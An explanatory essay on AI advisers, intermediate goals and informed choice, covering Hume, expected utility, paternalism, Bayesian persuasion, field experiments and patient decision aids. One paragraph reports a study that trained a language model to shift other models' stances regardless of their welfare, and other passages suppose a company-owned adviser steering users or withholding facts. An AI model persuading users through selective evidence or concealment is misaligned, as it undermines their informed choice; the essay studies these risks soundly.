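# Should AI systems help people reason better about their intermediate goals? Informed choice and the risk of manipulation

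## What is an intermediate goal, and how could better information change it?

An intermediate goal is something a person pursues because she believes it leads to something else she wants. A student works for a degree because she expects a secure income from it, and a man with high blood pressure keeps to a diet for the sake of his health. A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake. Writers on the subject also call these instrumental and terminal goals. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) explain that an instrumental goal gets its value from what it achieves, while a terminal goal has value independently of anything further. Which goals are terminal depends partly on one's philosophy. A hedonist, they note, may count happiness as one, and a deontologist, who thinks of morality as a matter of duty, may count acting by the moral law.

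Means-ends reasoning is working out which actions and intermediate goals best serve one's final goals. Philosophers call doing this well instrumental rationality. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking: it would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to do nothing. Means include more than tools and causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts registering for a conference as a means to attending it, and a vaccination as a means to finishing the school year, because it prevents an illness that might interfere. A means also need not guarantee its end. Degrees, diets and savings plans only make the hoped-for result more likely, so anyone who pursues them relies on an estimate that can be wrong.

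People now take questions of this kind to AI systems. An AI adviser that knows the employment figures better than the person asking can correct the beliefs her intermediate goals depend on. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay on the logic of goals, shows how quickly such a correction can change a goal. A man pockets his car keys to drive to a supermarket for chocolate, hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's stock, and takes the keys out again, though he likes chocolate as much as before. Intermediate goals are harder to recognize in longer chains. Someone who wants a gun ban to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that she wants less crime for the sake of something else, such as human lives.

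### Hume on reason and ends

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known statement of the view that reason finds means and does not set ends. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he says that reasoning works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects. Neither moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and if he cared nothing about the debt, the total would not matter to him. Learning that one thing causes another matters only to a person who already cares about one of them. Hume calls reason "the slave of the passions" because, he argues, it produces no impulse of its own and so cannot oppose one.

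Hume also argues that passions, in which he includes desires, cannot be false as beliefs can, because they, like thirst, do not represent anything. So people can call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve her end. Even then, her judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. Hume accepts the extreme consequence that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason.

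Hume writes that willing an action as a means is "only secondary", and that once he discovers the action will not have the expected effect, he must become indifferent to it. On this account, an adviser can use facts to change a person's intermediate goals but not her final ones.

This account can be disputed on two points. First, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival, value-based theory, on which a person's reasons for pursuing something depend on whether it is worth pursuing. A madman who wants a nuclear war and knows which button starts one acts coherently in pressing it, but on this theory he has no good reason to. Second, Hume's claim that desires give way "without any opposition" the moment a person sees her mistake is a prediction about human psychology, and it may be wrong. Hume himself grants a few paragraphs later that people often knowingly act against their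 interest.

### Ana's choice

Suppose Ana is considering a nursing degree. She wants a secure income, which she values at 100. To get the degree, she would have to give up her evenings with her parents, which she values at 20. She thinks her chance of a secure income is 0.4 with the degree and 0.3 without it. In this example, both the income and the evenings are final goals, though most people want an income for what it buys. The degree is an intermediate goal because she wants it only as a way to get a secure income.

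The standard way to combine values and chances is expected utility. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given that action:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a woman with pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and her probability of survival is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. Giving penicillin therefore has an expected utility of 0.9, and withholding it 0.3. If the person at the bedside came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, they would no longer want to give it, even though the utilities of life and death would be unchanged.

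For Ana, the degree scores 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 and staying as she is scores 0.3 × 100 = 30, so she stays. Two different events could reverse her decision.

| | Believed chance of security with the degree | Value of the evenings | Score of the degree | Score of staying | Ana's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.4 | 20 | 20 | 30 | stays |
| She learns the true chance | 0.7 | 20 | 50 | 30 | enrols |
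| She comes to care less about the evenings | 0.4 | 5 | 35 | 30 | enrols |

If Ana learns that the true chance with the degree is 0.7, the degree's score rises to 50 and her values stay the same. If she instead keeps her estimate of 0.4 but comes to value the evenings at 5, the score rises to 35 because her values have changed. With the evenings valued at 20, the degree wins once she puts its chance above 0.5. With the chance at 0.4, it wins once she values the evenings below 10.

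Ana's decision to stay made sense given what she believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes coherence, which is whether a person's attitudes and actions fit together, from what the person has reason to do given the facts. In its example, someone who wants a gin and tonic mixes tonic with petrol, believing the petrol is gin. That choice fits the person's beliefs but is still a terrible one. Ana's case is milder, but she also acted on a false belief, so a correct figure can improve her choice by her own standards without changing how she reasons.

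The figure has to be correct for Ana herself. The encyclopedia borrows the example of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book. He must accept the commission to do so, but if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. Suppose that Ana likewise might not follow through, with an even chance of finishing the nursing degree, that 0.7 is the chance of security for people who finish, and that dropping out would leave her with her old chance of 0.3 and the evenings gone. Her real chance of security is then 0.5, the degree scores 30, and she has no reason to prefer it. An adviser who quotes only the graduates' figure leaves her with a false estimate, even though the figure is true.

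Ana enrols in both of the last two rows of the table, so her behaviour alone does not show whether she learned something or came to care less about her parents' company. This is also a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which Gabriel (2020) describes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. A system using this method observes a person's behaviour, assumes it is the best available to them, and infers the goals behind it. If it saw Ana stay and assumed she knew the true chances, it would infer that her evenings are worth at least 40 to her, double the real figure. Gabriel concludes that learning from people's existing choices is not enough to make an AI system ethical, because people can be mistaken.

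Asking Ana a hypothetical question is a better way to find out why she enrolled than watching her. We could ask her what she would do if the chance turned out to be 0.4 after all. She would go back to staying if she had enrolled because of the figure, but carry on if she had enrolled because the evenings had dropped to 5. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* recommends questions of this form ("Would you do X if Y") for tracing where a value comes from, but warns that they can mislead, since people probably do not store the history of how they came to want things.

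The difference matters when someone asks whether Ana is better off. The corrected estimate makes her 20 points better off by values she held throughout. In the other case, if 0.4 was right all along, enrolling leaves her 5 points better off by her new values and 10 points worse off by her old ones, and we can't use the arithmetic to choose between those values. Such a change is not always something to regret. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein, 2020) mentions an enthusiastic meat-eater who comes to love salad, partly through learning and partly because his preferences change.

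### Informing, recommending, rewarding and deciding

An adviser can influence Ana's choice in several ways. One is to *inform* her, which means changing what she believes about the consequences of her options by giving her evidence, such as employment records for nurses in her region.

To *recommend* an option is to say that Ana should take it, which requires a view about how much her evenings are worth. With the chance at 0.7, the degree is right only for someone who values her evenings below 40. Anyone who tells Ana to take the degree has therefore assumed a value for her evenings, and she may never find out whether it was her own.

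*Rewarding* someone means changing the consequences of their choice. If a hospital offers Ana a bursary that is worth 15 points to her, the degree rises from 20 to 35, and she enrols without changing her estimate of her chances or how much she values her evenings. *Deciding for* her means making the choice for her, either outright or as a default that stands unless she objects.

In *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism* (2013), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly classifies government policies by what they act on. Automatic enrolment in a pension can change outcomes for people who do nothing, a fine changes what people do, a factual warning changes their beliefs, and a graphic warning campaign may change their preferences directly. He admits that the categories overlap. A fine can also inform people about how they ought to regard an activity, and a graphic warning may work by making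 them think the risk is larger. A nudge falls between informing people and deciding for them. Sunstein (2024) defines it as an intervention that steers people in a direction while allowing them to go their own way. Reminders and default rules qualify, but the bursary does not, because a nudge may not impose significant material incentives.

### Paternalism about means and about ends

Sunstein says a government acts paternalistically when it doubts that people's choices will promote their welfare and tries to influence those choices for their own good. His lectures deal with the state, but he grants that doctors, employers and bankers can be paternalistic too. An AI adviser could easily be added to that list.

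Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defend a mild form of paternalism. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein writes that their test is whether nudges make people better off "as judged by themselves". Their model is the satellite navigation device. The driver chooses the destination and the device finds a route, which she may ignore. This is paternalism about means, which accepts a person's ends and doubts only her way of reaching them. Paternalism about ends replaces her ends with someone else's. For example, an official might think longevity matters most and steer people toward it, although they would knowingly trade some years for a more exciting life.

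Whether paternalism is hard or soft is a separate question from whether it concerns means or ends. Sunstein classes fuel-economy standards as hard paternalism about means, because they remove options to save drivers money that the drivers want to save. Automatic enrolment in a political party would be soft paternalism about ends, because people could easily leave, but the default would still choose their politics for them. In Ana's case, an adviser who enrolled her by default because her own values favour the degree at 0.7 would be a paternalist about means. An adviser who tried to lower the 20 to 5 because he thought a grown woman should not spend her evenings with her parents would be a paternalist about ends, however gently he did it.

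The economist Douglas Bernheim, whose work Sunstein discusses in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, offers a reason for treating means and ends differently. He separates direct judgements, about outcomes people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgements, about what leads to those outcomes. His character Norma prefers apples to pears and picks the red box expecting an apple, but it holds a pear. Her mistake about the box is no reason to overrule her preference for apples. Sunstein agrees that nearly all the errors behavioural economists study are errors about means. He is less sure that the two kinds of judgement can be separated, since Norma may like apples only because she thinks they are healthy. Critics doubt more generally that advice can keep means and ends separate.

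Plain information may not be paternalistic at all. Sunstein argues that if a government gave people accurate information about everything they cared about, it would only be helping them form accurate beliefs. But real disclosure is selective. American regulators put fuel economy on car labels, but not acceleration or style, which drew buyers' attention to one feature among many. They considered giving cars letter grades but decided against it, partly because buyers might have read an "A" as a judgment of the whole car. Sunstein thinks that highlighting a feature people already care about, such as money, usually intrudes very little on their ends. Ana's adviser faces the same choice when it decides whether to mention the evening class timetable along with the employment figures.

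Here, persuasion means any communication intended to change what people believe or do, including both honest argument and trickery. Manipulation means influence that works by undermining or bypassing a person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. An adviser can manipulate someone without changing their values. If the true chance were 0.4 and an adviser lied to Ana that it was 0.7, her estimate of the degree's value would rise to 50 and she would enrol. Her values would be unchanged, but she would have made the worse choice by those values.

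Gabriel asks whether an AI system should carry out what a person intends or do what is good for her when she lacks important information or reasons badly. Helping her reason better about her intermediate goals seems to do both, but it carries risks. The conversation that corrects Ana's 0.4 can also wear down her 20, and the company that owns the adviser may want her to enroll for its own reasons. Whether AI systems should take on this role, and on what conditions, depends on how far an adviser can correct the first number without wearing down the second or steering her to suit the company.

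## Does true information always help a person choose?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of someone who updates correctly on it. For Good, updating correctly means adopting the probabilities the person had already assigned on the supposition that this evidence would turn up, which philosophers call conditionalization.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces Good's proof to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer published in 1957. A gambler can work out a horse's chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact plus everything else she knows. Ayer asked why, if both calculations are correct, she should bet using the one based on more evidence. Good answered that she can expect to do at least as well with it. Frank Ramsey had earlier proved a similar result in a note that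 Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986, and the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

### Good's theorem

Suppose Ana's estimate of 0.4 for the nursing degree averages over two possibilities. There is a 0.4 chance that the local hospital is expanding, in which case the degree gives her a 0.7 chance of a secure income. If it is not expanding, the degree gives her a 0.2 chance. A secure income is worth 100 to her and her evenings are worth 20, so the degree scores 50 if the hospital is expanding and 0 if it is not. Staying scores 30 either way.

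Without evidence about the hospital, she expects 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 0 = 20 from the degree and 30 from staying, so she stays. If she can first find out whether the hospital is expanding, she will enrol if it is and stay if it is not, which gives her an expected score of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 30 = 38. Finding out therefore raises her expected score by 8 points.

Good's proof covers every case of this kind. Write h for the ways the world might be, e for the things a person might learn, and a for her options. The two expectations are:

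choosing now = max_a Σ_h P(h) × U(a, h)

looking first = Σ_e P(e) × max_a Σ_h P(h | e) × U(a, h)

Here max_a means that she takes whichever option scores highest. Suppose staying is Ana's best option now. She can still stay whatever she learns, so her best option will then score at least as high as staying does by her new probabilities. Averaged over everything she might learn, the score of staying equals its original score, because P(e) × P(h | e), summed over all e, gives P(h). Looking first therefore has an average score at least as high as choosing now. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that picks the best tax regime for each state separately. Total net income cannot be lower than under the best single regime for the whole country.

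Looking first scores strictly higher only if something she might learn would change her choice. If a hospital expansion raised Ana's chance only to 0.45, the degree would score at most 25. She would stay whatever she heard, so looking first would not raise her score.

Good's result is about expected outcomes, so free information can still lead to a bad one. Ana may hear that the hospital is expanding, enrol, and still be among the 30 percent who don't get a secure income. The information must also be free in every sense, including time and lost opportunities, and looking must not change the facts on which her success depends.

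Ahmed and Salow argue that looking can do harm even under these conditions. Their example is a clock face with no markings and a single hand, which can point in any of sixty directions. An observer can place the hand only to within one step, so if it points to 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so she favours "even", although 53 is odd. Wherever the hand points, a glance makes her favour the wrong answer in this way. If someone offers her bets on odd and even that cost 60 cents and pay a dollar, she will buy the losing one every time. The example relies on the disputed claim that people cannot always tell what evidence they have received. It is unlikely to matter much to Ana, who can read a report and know what it says.

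### When the adviser chooses the evidence

Good's theorem still holds when someone with a stake in the decision selects the evidence, but it may then guarantee very little. Economists study this kind of selection as Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, which is narrower than the everyday sense because it excludes tricks and emotional appeals. In this setting, the people who receive the information understand how it was produced and respond to it rationally.

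The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and wants to reach the correct verdict. The prosecutor only wants a conviction. He decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but he must report the results honestly. If his investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates 3 in 7 of the innocent. After an incriminating result, the judge, who knows all this, finds guilt and innocence equally likely. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts in that case, so she convicts 60 percent of the time. She is right 70 percent of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

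A college that earns a fee for every student could treat Ana the same way. It commissions a survey of the job outlook and publishes the result, whatever it is. Ana knows that the college chose the survey's method so that the result is always "good" when the hospital is expanding, and is also "good" 4 times in 9 when the hospital is not expanding.

Ana will see a good result with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 4/9, or about 67 percent. Given a good result, the chance that the hospital is expanding is 0.4 ÷ 0.67 = 0.6, so the degree scores 0.6 × 50 = 30, the same as staying, and she enrols. A bad result proves that the hospital is not expanding, so she stays and again expects 30. The college has raised the chance that she enrols from zero to about 67 percent, compared with 40 percent if it had told her the whole truth, and Ana has gained nothing. No one has misled her on average, because she believes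 0.6 two thirds of the time and 0 one third of the time, which averages to the 0.4 she started with.

The example does not depend on the tie. The college could use a survey that comes out good only 4 times in 10 when the hospital is not expanding, so that Ana would have a real reason to enrol after a good result. She would then enrol 64 percent of the time and expect 30.8, still far short of 38.

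Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing an adviser's interests closer to those of the person choosing can lead the adviser to reveal less.

Their model assumes that the sender commits to an investigation in advance and cannot distort what it finds. They argue that this is sometimes realistic. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals accept a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Someone who asks a chatbot about nursing usually has no such registry to check.

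Relaxing the assumption does not necessarily protect her. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes stay the same if the sender may conceal results, as long as whatever he does say is verifiable and the receiver knows which investigation he chose. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) extends this to senders who choose strategically which results to disclose. The receiver allows for the selection and can end up with the same beliefs as under full commitment. This requires that she respond to silence with the action the sender likes least, as Ana does by staying at home. Silence would help the college only if Ana were already inclined to enrol and took it to mean that the college had not looked into the matter.

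A sender can gain less when the receiver doesn't know how much he is hiding. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a sender who announces one experiment and can then privately run others and show only the results he likes. The sender can no longer get everything that commitment would give him if the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many experiments he can run, and if showing selected extra results would help the sender after his best announced experiment. This limit doesn't apply to Ana's college. A bad survey proves that the hospital is not expanding, so no further survey could persuade her to enrol, and after a good one she enrols without seeing another.

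Language models can learn to persuade in a similar way. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had one model try to shift another model's stance on contested claims. Stronger senders such as DeepSeek-R1 achieved larger shifts. Cheng and You then trained a three-billion-parameter model, rewarding it according to the receiver's final stance, regardless of whether the receiver was better off. It became about as persuasive as much larger models, and the improvement carried over to receivers it had not trained against. All the receivers were models, and the 45 people in the study only judged whether the receivers' changes of stance were reasonable. The experiment is therefore evidence that models can learn to choose information strategically, but we can infer little from it about how people would respond.

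### When true information does harm

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if the receiver reasons correctly and understands the situation, the sender cannot do better with any other form of communication, honest or not. The college therefore cannot get above 67 percent unless Ana misunderstands what she hears.

Suppose Ana takes "good outlook" as proof that the hospital is expanding. The college can choose a survey that always gives that result. She then enrols every time, expecting the degree to be worth 50, when it is worth 20 on average. Even though the college reports the survey accurately, she ends up 10 points worse off on average than if she had heard nothing. If she were more careful, she would notice that such a survey carries no information, and she would stay where she is.

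Her mistake can be much smaller than that. People often neglect base rates, meaning they judge evidence without considering how likely the hypothesis was beforehand. If Ana knows the college's rule but reasons as though the hospital were equally likely to be expanding or not, the college can choose a survey that comes out good 2 times in 3 when the hospital is not expanding. After a good result, she puts the probability of expansion at 0.6, when it should be 0.5.

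| What Ana receives | How often she enrols | What she can really expect |
|---|---|---|
| No information | never | 30 |
| The truth about the hospital | 40% | 38 |
| The college's survey, read correctly | 67% | 30 |
| A survey designed for someone who neglects base rates | 80% | 26 |
| A survey that is always good, taken as proof | 100% | 20 |

A person who knows she might make such mistakes can have good reason to refuse free information. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth points out that Good's proof assumes both that a person will update correctly and that she is certain of this beforehand. Neth's example is a gambler who may watch one toss of a possibly biased coin before betting on the next. If she interprets the toss correctly, she makes a small bet and gains a third of a dollar on average. If she reads too much into it, she may make a larger, riskier bet that loses two dollars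 on average. Once she thinks the chance of overreacting is above one in seven, she can expect to do better by not watching.

Neth uses this to explain why people might sensibly decline some medical tests, or avoid checking their investments every day. A blood marker that has risen within the normal range may mean nothing, but a worried patient can see a trend and ask for more tests. The same reasoning applies to someone reading a social media feed or listening to a manipulative acquaintance. Even if everything she is shown or told is true, someone chose it to influence her, and she may suspect that she will not weigh it properly. This is a reason to be cautious about an adviser with something to sell. It doesn't show how often people misread true information, which presumably depends on how the adviser presents it.

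Too much information can also do harm because it takes time and effort to process. Neth remarks that nobody thinks a shopper must read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner. The truth about the hospital is worth 8 points to Ana, so if finding it means reading a long report, and the time and effort outweigh those 8 points, she should choose without it. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that information takes no time or effort to obtain and use. An adviser who hands over everything it knows may therefore leave her worse off than one who picks out the relevant line, but she would again have to trust the adviser to pick well.

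### Ignorance and self-control

Some people might be better off not knowing a fact, even if they would understand it perfectly. Suppose a rich meal would give the man who diets because of his blood pressure 10 points of pleasure and later do him either 12 or 40 points of harm, with equal probability. When he plans his week, he wants to refuse the meal in both cases. At the table, though, he is present-biased and counts later harm at only half its value. If he doesn't know which harm he faces, he weighs the pleasure of 10 against half the average harm of 26, which is 13, and refuses. If he learns that the harm is only 12, he counts it as 6 and eats, which leaves him 2 points worse off by the standard he used when planning.

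*Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) shows that such people may stop learning about a future harm even when further information is free. Good's theorem does not cover them, because it assumes that a person's preferences stay the same between deciding whether to seek information and acting on it.

An adviser could help some people by giving them less precise information. In *Information Nudges and Self-Control*, Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues (2022) work out the best warning for present-biased consumers who don't know their own risk. Everyone above some cutoff gets the same message, "high risk", because the average risk in that group is alarming enough to make all of them abstain. If they learned their exact risks, those just above the cutoff would consume anyway. People without present bias would do best knowing their exact risk. But the designer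 must know precisely how present-biased the audience is. A lobbyist for the producer would also choose a cutoff, but would set it so that the warning deterred as few people as possible. A policymaker who overlooked consumers' self-control problems might mistake that warning for a sincere health measure.

Some people avoid information for reasons other than discipline. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58 percent of subjects ignored free information about calories. As a result, those at risk ate significantly more, because their ignorance gave them an excuse to indulge. An adviser who sees someone avoid a figure therefore can't tell from that alone whether that person would be better off without it.

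### What truthfulness guarantees

If Ana knows how a truthful adviser selects its facts, weighs those facts correctly and without effort, and sticks to her plans, she can expect at least the 30 points she would have had without the adviser. Truthfulness alone does not guarantee her any of the further 8 points. To get all of them, she needs an adviser that will tell her whatever would change her decision, including the news that would keep her at home.

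Even a well-meaning adviser may hesitate to share true information. Neth notes that Good's argument fails when one person decides whether another should receive information, a point Good himself took up in 1974. Suppose Ana already thought the hospital had a 0.65 probability of expanding and meant to enrol, and her adviser had seen the signed building contract but was not free to mention it. Ana would have good reason to read a newspaper forecast that is usually right, but the adviser would know that if it changed her decision, it would lead her away from the better choice. The adviser would then have a reason to keep the forecast from her for her own good, and she could not check whether that was the real reason.

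## How far do facts alone change what people do?

Good's theorem describes someone who reads a fact correctly and then acts on it. To find out what people do with facts, researchers have given information to one randomly chosen group, withheld it from another, and left both groups free to choose. Some people changed their decisions after hearing two or three figures, while others did not act on information about money they could have claimed.

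### Earnings figures for Dominican schoolboys

The experiment closest to Ana's case took place in the Dominican Republic, where only 25 to 30 percent of young people completed secondary school. *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (Jensen, 2010) surveyed 2,250 boys in eighth grade, the last compulsory year. Men in their thirties who had finished secondary school earned about 4,500 pesos a month, about 1,300 more than men who had finished only primary school. The boys expected finishing secondary school to add 329 pesos a month to their own earnings, and 42 percent expected it to add nothing. Most said they learned about earnings mainly from people they knew in their community.

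At half the schools, chosen at random, interviewers ended the survey by reading out the average earnings and repeating the main figures. They added that these were averages and that nobody could predict what a particular boy would earn. Over the next four years, the boys who heard the figures completed an average of 0.20 more years of school than the others. They were also 4 percentage points more likely to return to school the following year, though that difference was only marginally significant. Of the boys who heard the figures, 32 percent finished secondary school, compared with 30 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

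The boys took in only part of the information, and it changed their decisions less than their beliefs. Four to six months after hearing that the gap was 1,300 pesos, they estimated it at 765 pesos for themselves and 712 for other men. About 28 percent had raised the estimate for themselves by at least 1,000 pesos, compared with 7 percent of the control group. The information therefore led roughly 21 more boys in 100 to raise their estimates by that much, but only 4 more in 100 to go back to school.

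Poverty probably explains part of the difference. The figures added 0.33 years of schooling in the better-off half of households but only 0.04 years in the poorer half, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The poorer boys had revised their estimates about as much as the better-off boys. Jensen thinks many of their families could not afford more school or borrow to pay for it, but he is cautious about this comparison because he did not design the experiment around income. The poorer boys also started with lower estimates, so the same increase may have left more of them still thinking school was not worth it.

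Jensen also worries that an average can mislead, as the graduates' figure misled Ana, who might not finish her degree. Boys who leave school early may gain less from staying than boys who already stay. Because his data don't cover later earnings, we know that the figures changed some boys' decisions about school but not how those decisions turned out.

### Test scores for parents in North Carolina

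In *Information, School Choice, and Academic Achievement*, Hastings and Weinstein (2007) studied a North Carolina school district where parents could apply to schools outside their neighbourhood. The district gave them a guide of about 100 pages in which each school described its own strengths. Parents who wanted test scores had to look up each school separately on the district's website.

In the summer of 2004, a federal law required the district to send families at sixteen low-performing schools the test scores for every school, and to let them choose again. In the spring, 11 percent of these families had asked for a different school, and in the summer the share rose by 5 points. The families who switched chose schools with much higher scores than their spring choices. But the same notice also told families that their current school had missed its official targets, so the scores were not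 the only new information they received.

Two years later, Hastings and Weinstein ran a randomized experiment with a one-page list of schools ranked by score. Families at schools the law had not sanctioned otherwise received no scores. Among them, the list raised the share asking for a different school by about 7 percentage points, from 31 percent. A version that added the odds of admission had a similar estimated effect that was not statistically significant. At the sanctioned schools, where every family already received the longer list, the one-page version made no detectable difference. Simplifying the figures further may not have mattered once parents had them, or the parents most likely to respond may have moved their children in earlier years.

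Distance also mattered. In 2004, families with much higher-scoring schools within five miles were 9 to 11 percentage points more likely to respond. A parent with no good school nearby could believe every number on the list and still reasonably keep her child in the same school.

### HIV rates for Kenyan teenagers

In western Kenya, the official HIV curriculum told pupils to abstain from sex until marriage and did not discuss which partners carried more risk. *Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information?* (Dupas, 2011) compared this curriculum with more specific information in an experiment covering 328 primary schools. About half the schools, chosen at random, received teacher training on the official curriculum. In 71 schools, also chosen at random, a visitor from a charity spent 40 minutes with the eighth grade and wrote HIV rates by age and sex on the blackboard. In a nearby city, the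 rate was 4 percent for boys aged 15 to 19 and 32 percent for men in their thirties. Only 29 percent of the girls had known that older men were more likely to be infected.

Dupas used pregnancy as an objective sign of unprotected sex. Within a year, 5.4 percent of girls in the comparison schools had become pregnant or had a child. The rate was 1.5 percentage points (28 percent) lower in the schools that received the figures, though the result is significant only at the 10 percent level. The difference came mainly from fewer pregnancies with men more than five years older than the girls. Teacher training had no effect on pregnancy, even though pupils at those schools later scored higher on tests of HIV knowledge.

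The girls could behave this way without new final goals. A girl who wanted to stay healthy had learned which relationships endangered her health. Acting on the information could still mean giving up money, which older men often gave their girlfriends. Self-reports from pupils who went on to secondary school suggest that sexual activity with boys of the same age increased, along with condom use. Dupas had considered this possibility beforehand. Information that makes each person safer can still harm public health if it encourages more people to take a small risk, because they may not consider the danger to others.

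However, during the visit the pupils also watched and discussed a ten-minute film in which a shopkeeper offers a schoolgirl gifts and plans to rape her. The film may have changed how girls felt about older men as well as what they believed about HIV. Dupas could not check whether the effect was concentrated among girls who had not known the facts, because the initial survey was anonymous.

### Information about college aid, with and without help

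American students apply for federal college aid on a long form called the FAFSA. In *The Role of Simplification and Information in College Decisions*, Bettinger, Long and colleagues (2009) worked with the tax preparation company H&R Block to test two kinds of assistance. One group received help filling in the form and an estimate of the aid they could get. Another received only the information about aid. The experiment included 26,162 people at 156 tax offices in Ohio and North Carolina, according to *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions*, a summary by the poverty research centre J-PAL.

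People who received help were substantially more likely to submit the form and to enrol in college the following autumn, and they received more aid. Information alone had no significant effect on how many people submitted the form. The information was therefore not enough, although the study did not test help without it. Helping Ana fill in a form goes beyond informing her, because it makes one of her options easier to take.

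Sending students information about college has had mixed results. The economists Caroline Hoxby and Sarah Turner sent high-achieving, low-income students information about colleges and their real costs, along with application fee waivers. More of these students then went to selective colleges. When the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, later sent similar material to hundreds of thousands of students, their enrolment hardly changed overall. A national experiment with information and remote advising about federal aid had some positive effects on students who had not yet applied for it, but they did not receive more aid or do better academically. The larger campaigns may have reached fewer students who didn't already know the facts.

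### When a fact changes a choice

Jensen expected his figures to change the choices only of boys who underestimated the value of school and had nothing else keeping them out of it. Boys who already knew the figures would learn nothing new, and a correction can be too small to change a decision, as in Ana's case. If Ana cannot pay the fees, she may not enrol even if she comes to want the degree.

The other experiments fit this account fairly well. Kenyan pupils whose teachers had taken the training could better explain what HIV stands for and how it spreads, but those facts did not help a girl choose between partners. Dupas reports that information alone has often failed to change health behaviour in the United States, including food choices. By contrast, households in Bangladesh were more likely to switch wells after learning that their own well had unsafe levels of arsenic. That fact was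 specific to them, and those that switched had another well to use.

The account is easier to apply after a study's results are known than before, because a researcher who sees no effect can always suppose that people already knew the fact or could not act on it. Jensen's experiment supports the account more firmly because he measured beliefs before and after, and could compare richer and poorer families.

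Correct information can also change behavior in ways the adviser dislikes. Jensen mentions a finding that people overestimate the risk of lung cancer from smoking, and smoke less as a result. Telling them the true risk would make their beliefs more accurate, but might lead them to smoke more. Researchers who measure only the change they hoped for, such as more schooling or fewer pregnancies, cannot tell whether each person made a better choice by her own standards.

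### Patient decision aids

Medical researchers have tried to measure directly how far facts alone change what people do. A patient decision aid, such as a booklet or website, helps someone choose between treatments, or decide whether to have a screening test, when the right choice depends on what she values. According to *Physicians' intentions and use of three patient decision aids*, an aid usually explains the condition, the options and where the evidence is uncertain, and gives the probabilities of benefits and harms. It describes the options in enough detail for the patient to imagine their physical, emotional and social effects, and prompts her to consider which of these matter most to her. It also guides her through the steps of deciding and helps her explain her values to her doctor or family.

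A decision aid for Ana would tell her how likely she is to have a secure income with and without the degree, describe a week of evening classes, and ask how much she would mind missing her parents. It would leave the decision to her. The trials test more than the effect of facts alone, because the aids also ask people about their values.

The International Patient Decision Aid Standards give developers and researchers shared criteria for these aids. Reder and Kolip (2017), in *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, used them to develop an aid for women invited to Germany's breast-screening programme for the first time. The standards also guide what researchers measure, including how much patients know, whether they feel clear about their values, and whether their choices match those values.

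### Measuring a value-congruent choice

A woman who understands mammography may have good reason to decline it, so a trial of a decision aid should not count more screening as success. *Impact of an informed choice invitation on uptake of screening for diabetes*, the protocol for a British trial, describes an informed choice as one that is based on the best current evidence, reflects the person's values, and is made without deception or coercion. Reder and Kolip randomly assigned a sample of 7,400 women aged 50 to receive a decision aid or the standard brochure. They measured informed choice by each woman's knowledge, her attitude to screening, and whether she intended to take part or did so.

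On a measure like this, a woman makes an informed choice if she knows the facts and her decision to attend or stay away matches her attitude to screening. A woman who knows too little has not made an informed choice, whatever she does. Researchers can therefore call an aid successful even if the number of women screened stays the same or falls.

Stacey and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, review 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants, covering 71 decisions from cancer screening to joint replacement. They compare decision aids with usual care and rate their certainty in each result. High certainty means the true effect is very likely close to the estimate. Moderate certainty means it is probably close but could be substantially different.

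| Outcome | People given an aid, compared with usual care | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice matches informed values | 1.75 times as likely (range 1.44 to 2.13) | 21 | moderate |
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | high |
| Accurate perception of risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | high |
| Indecision about personal values | 7.9 points lower | 55 | high |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 | high |
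| Regret about the decision | no difference | 22 | high |

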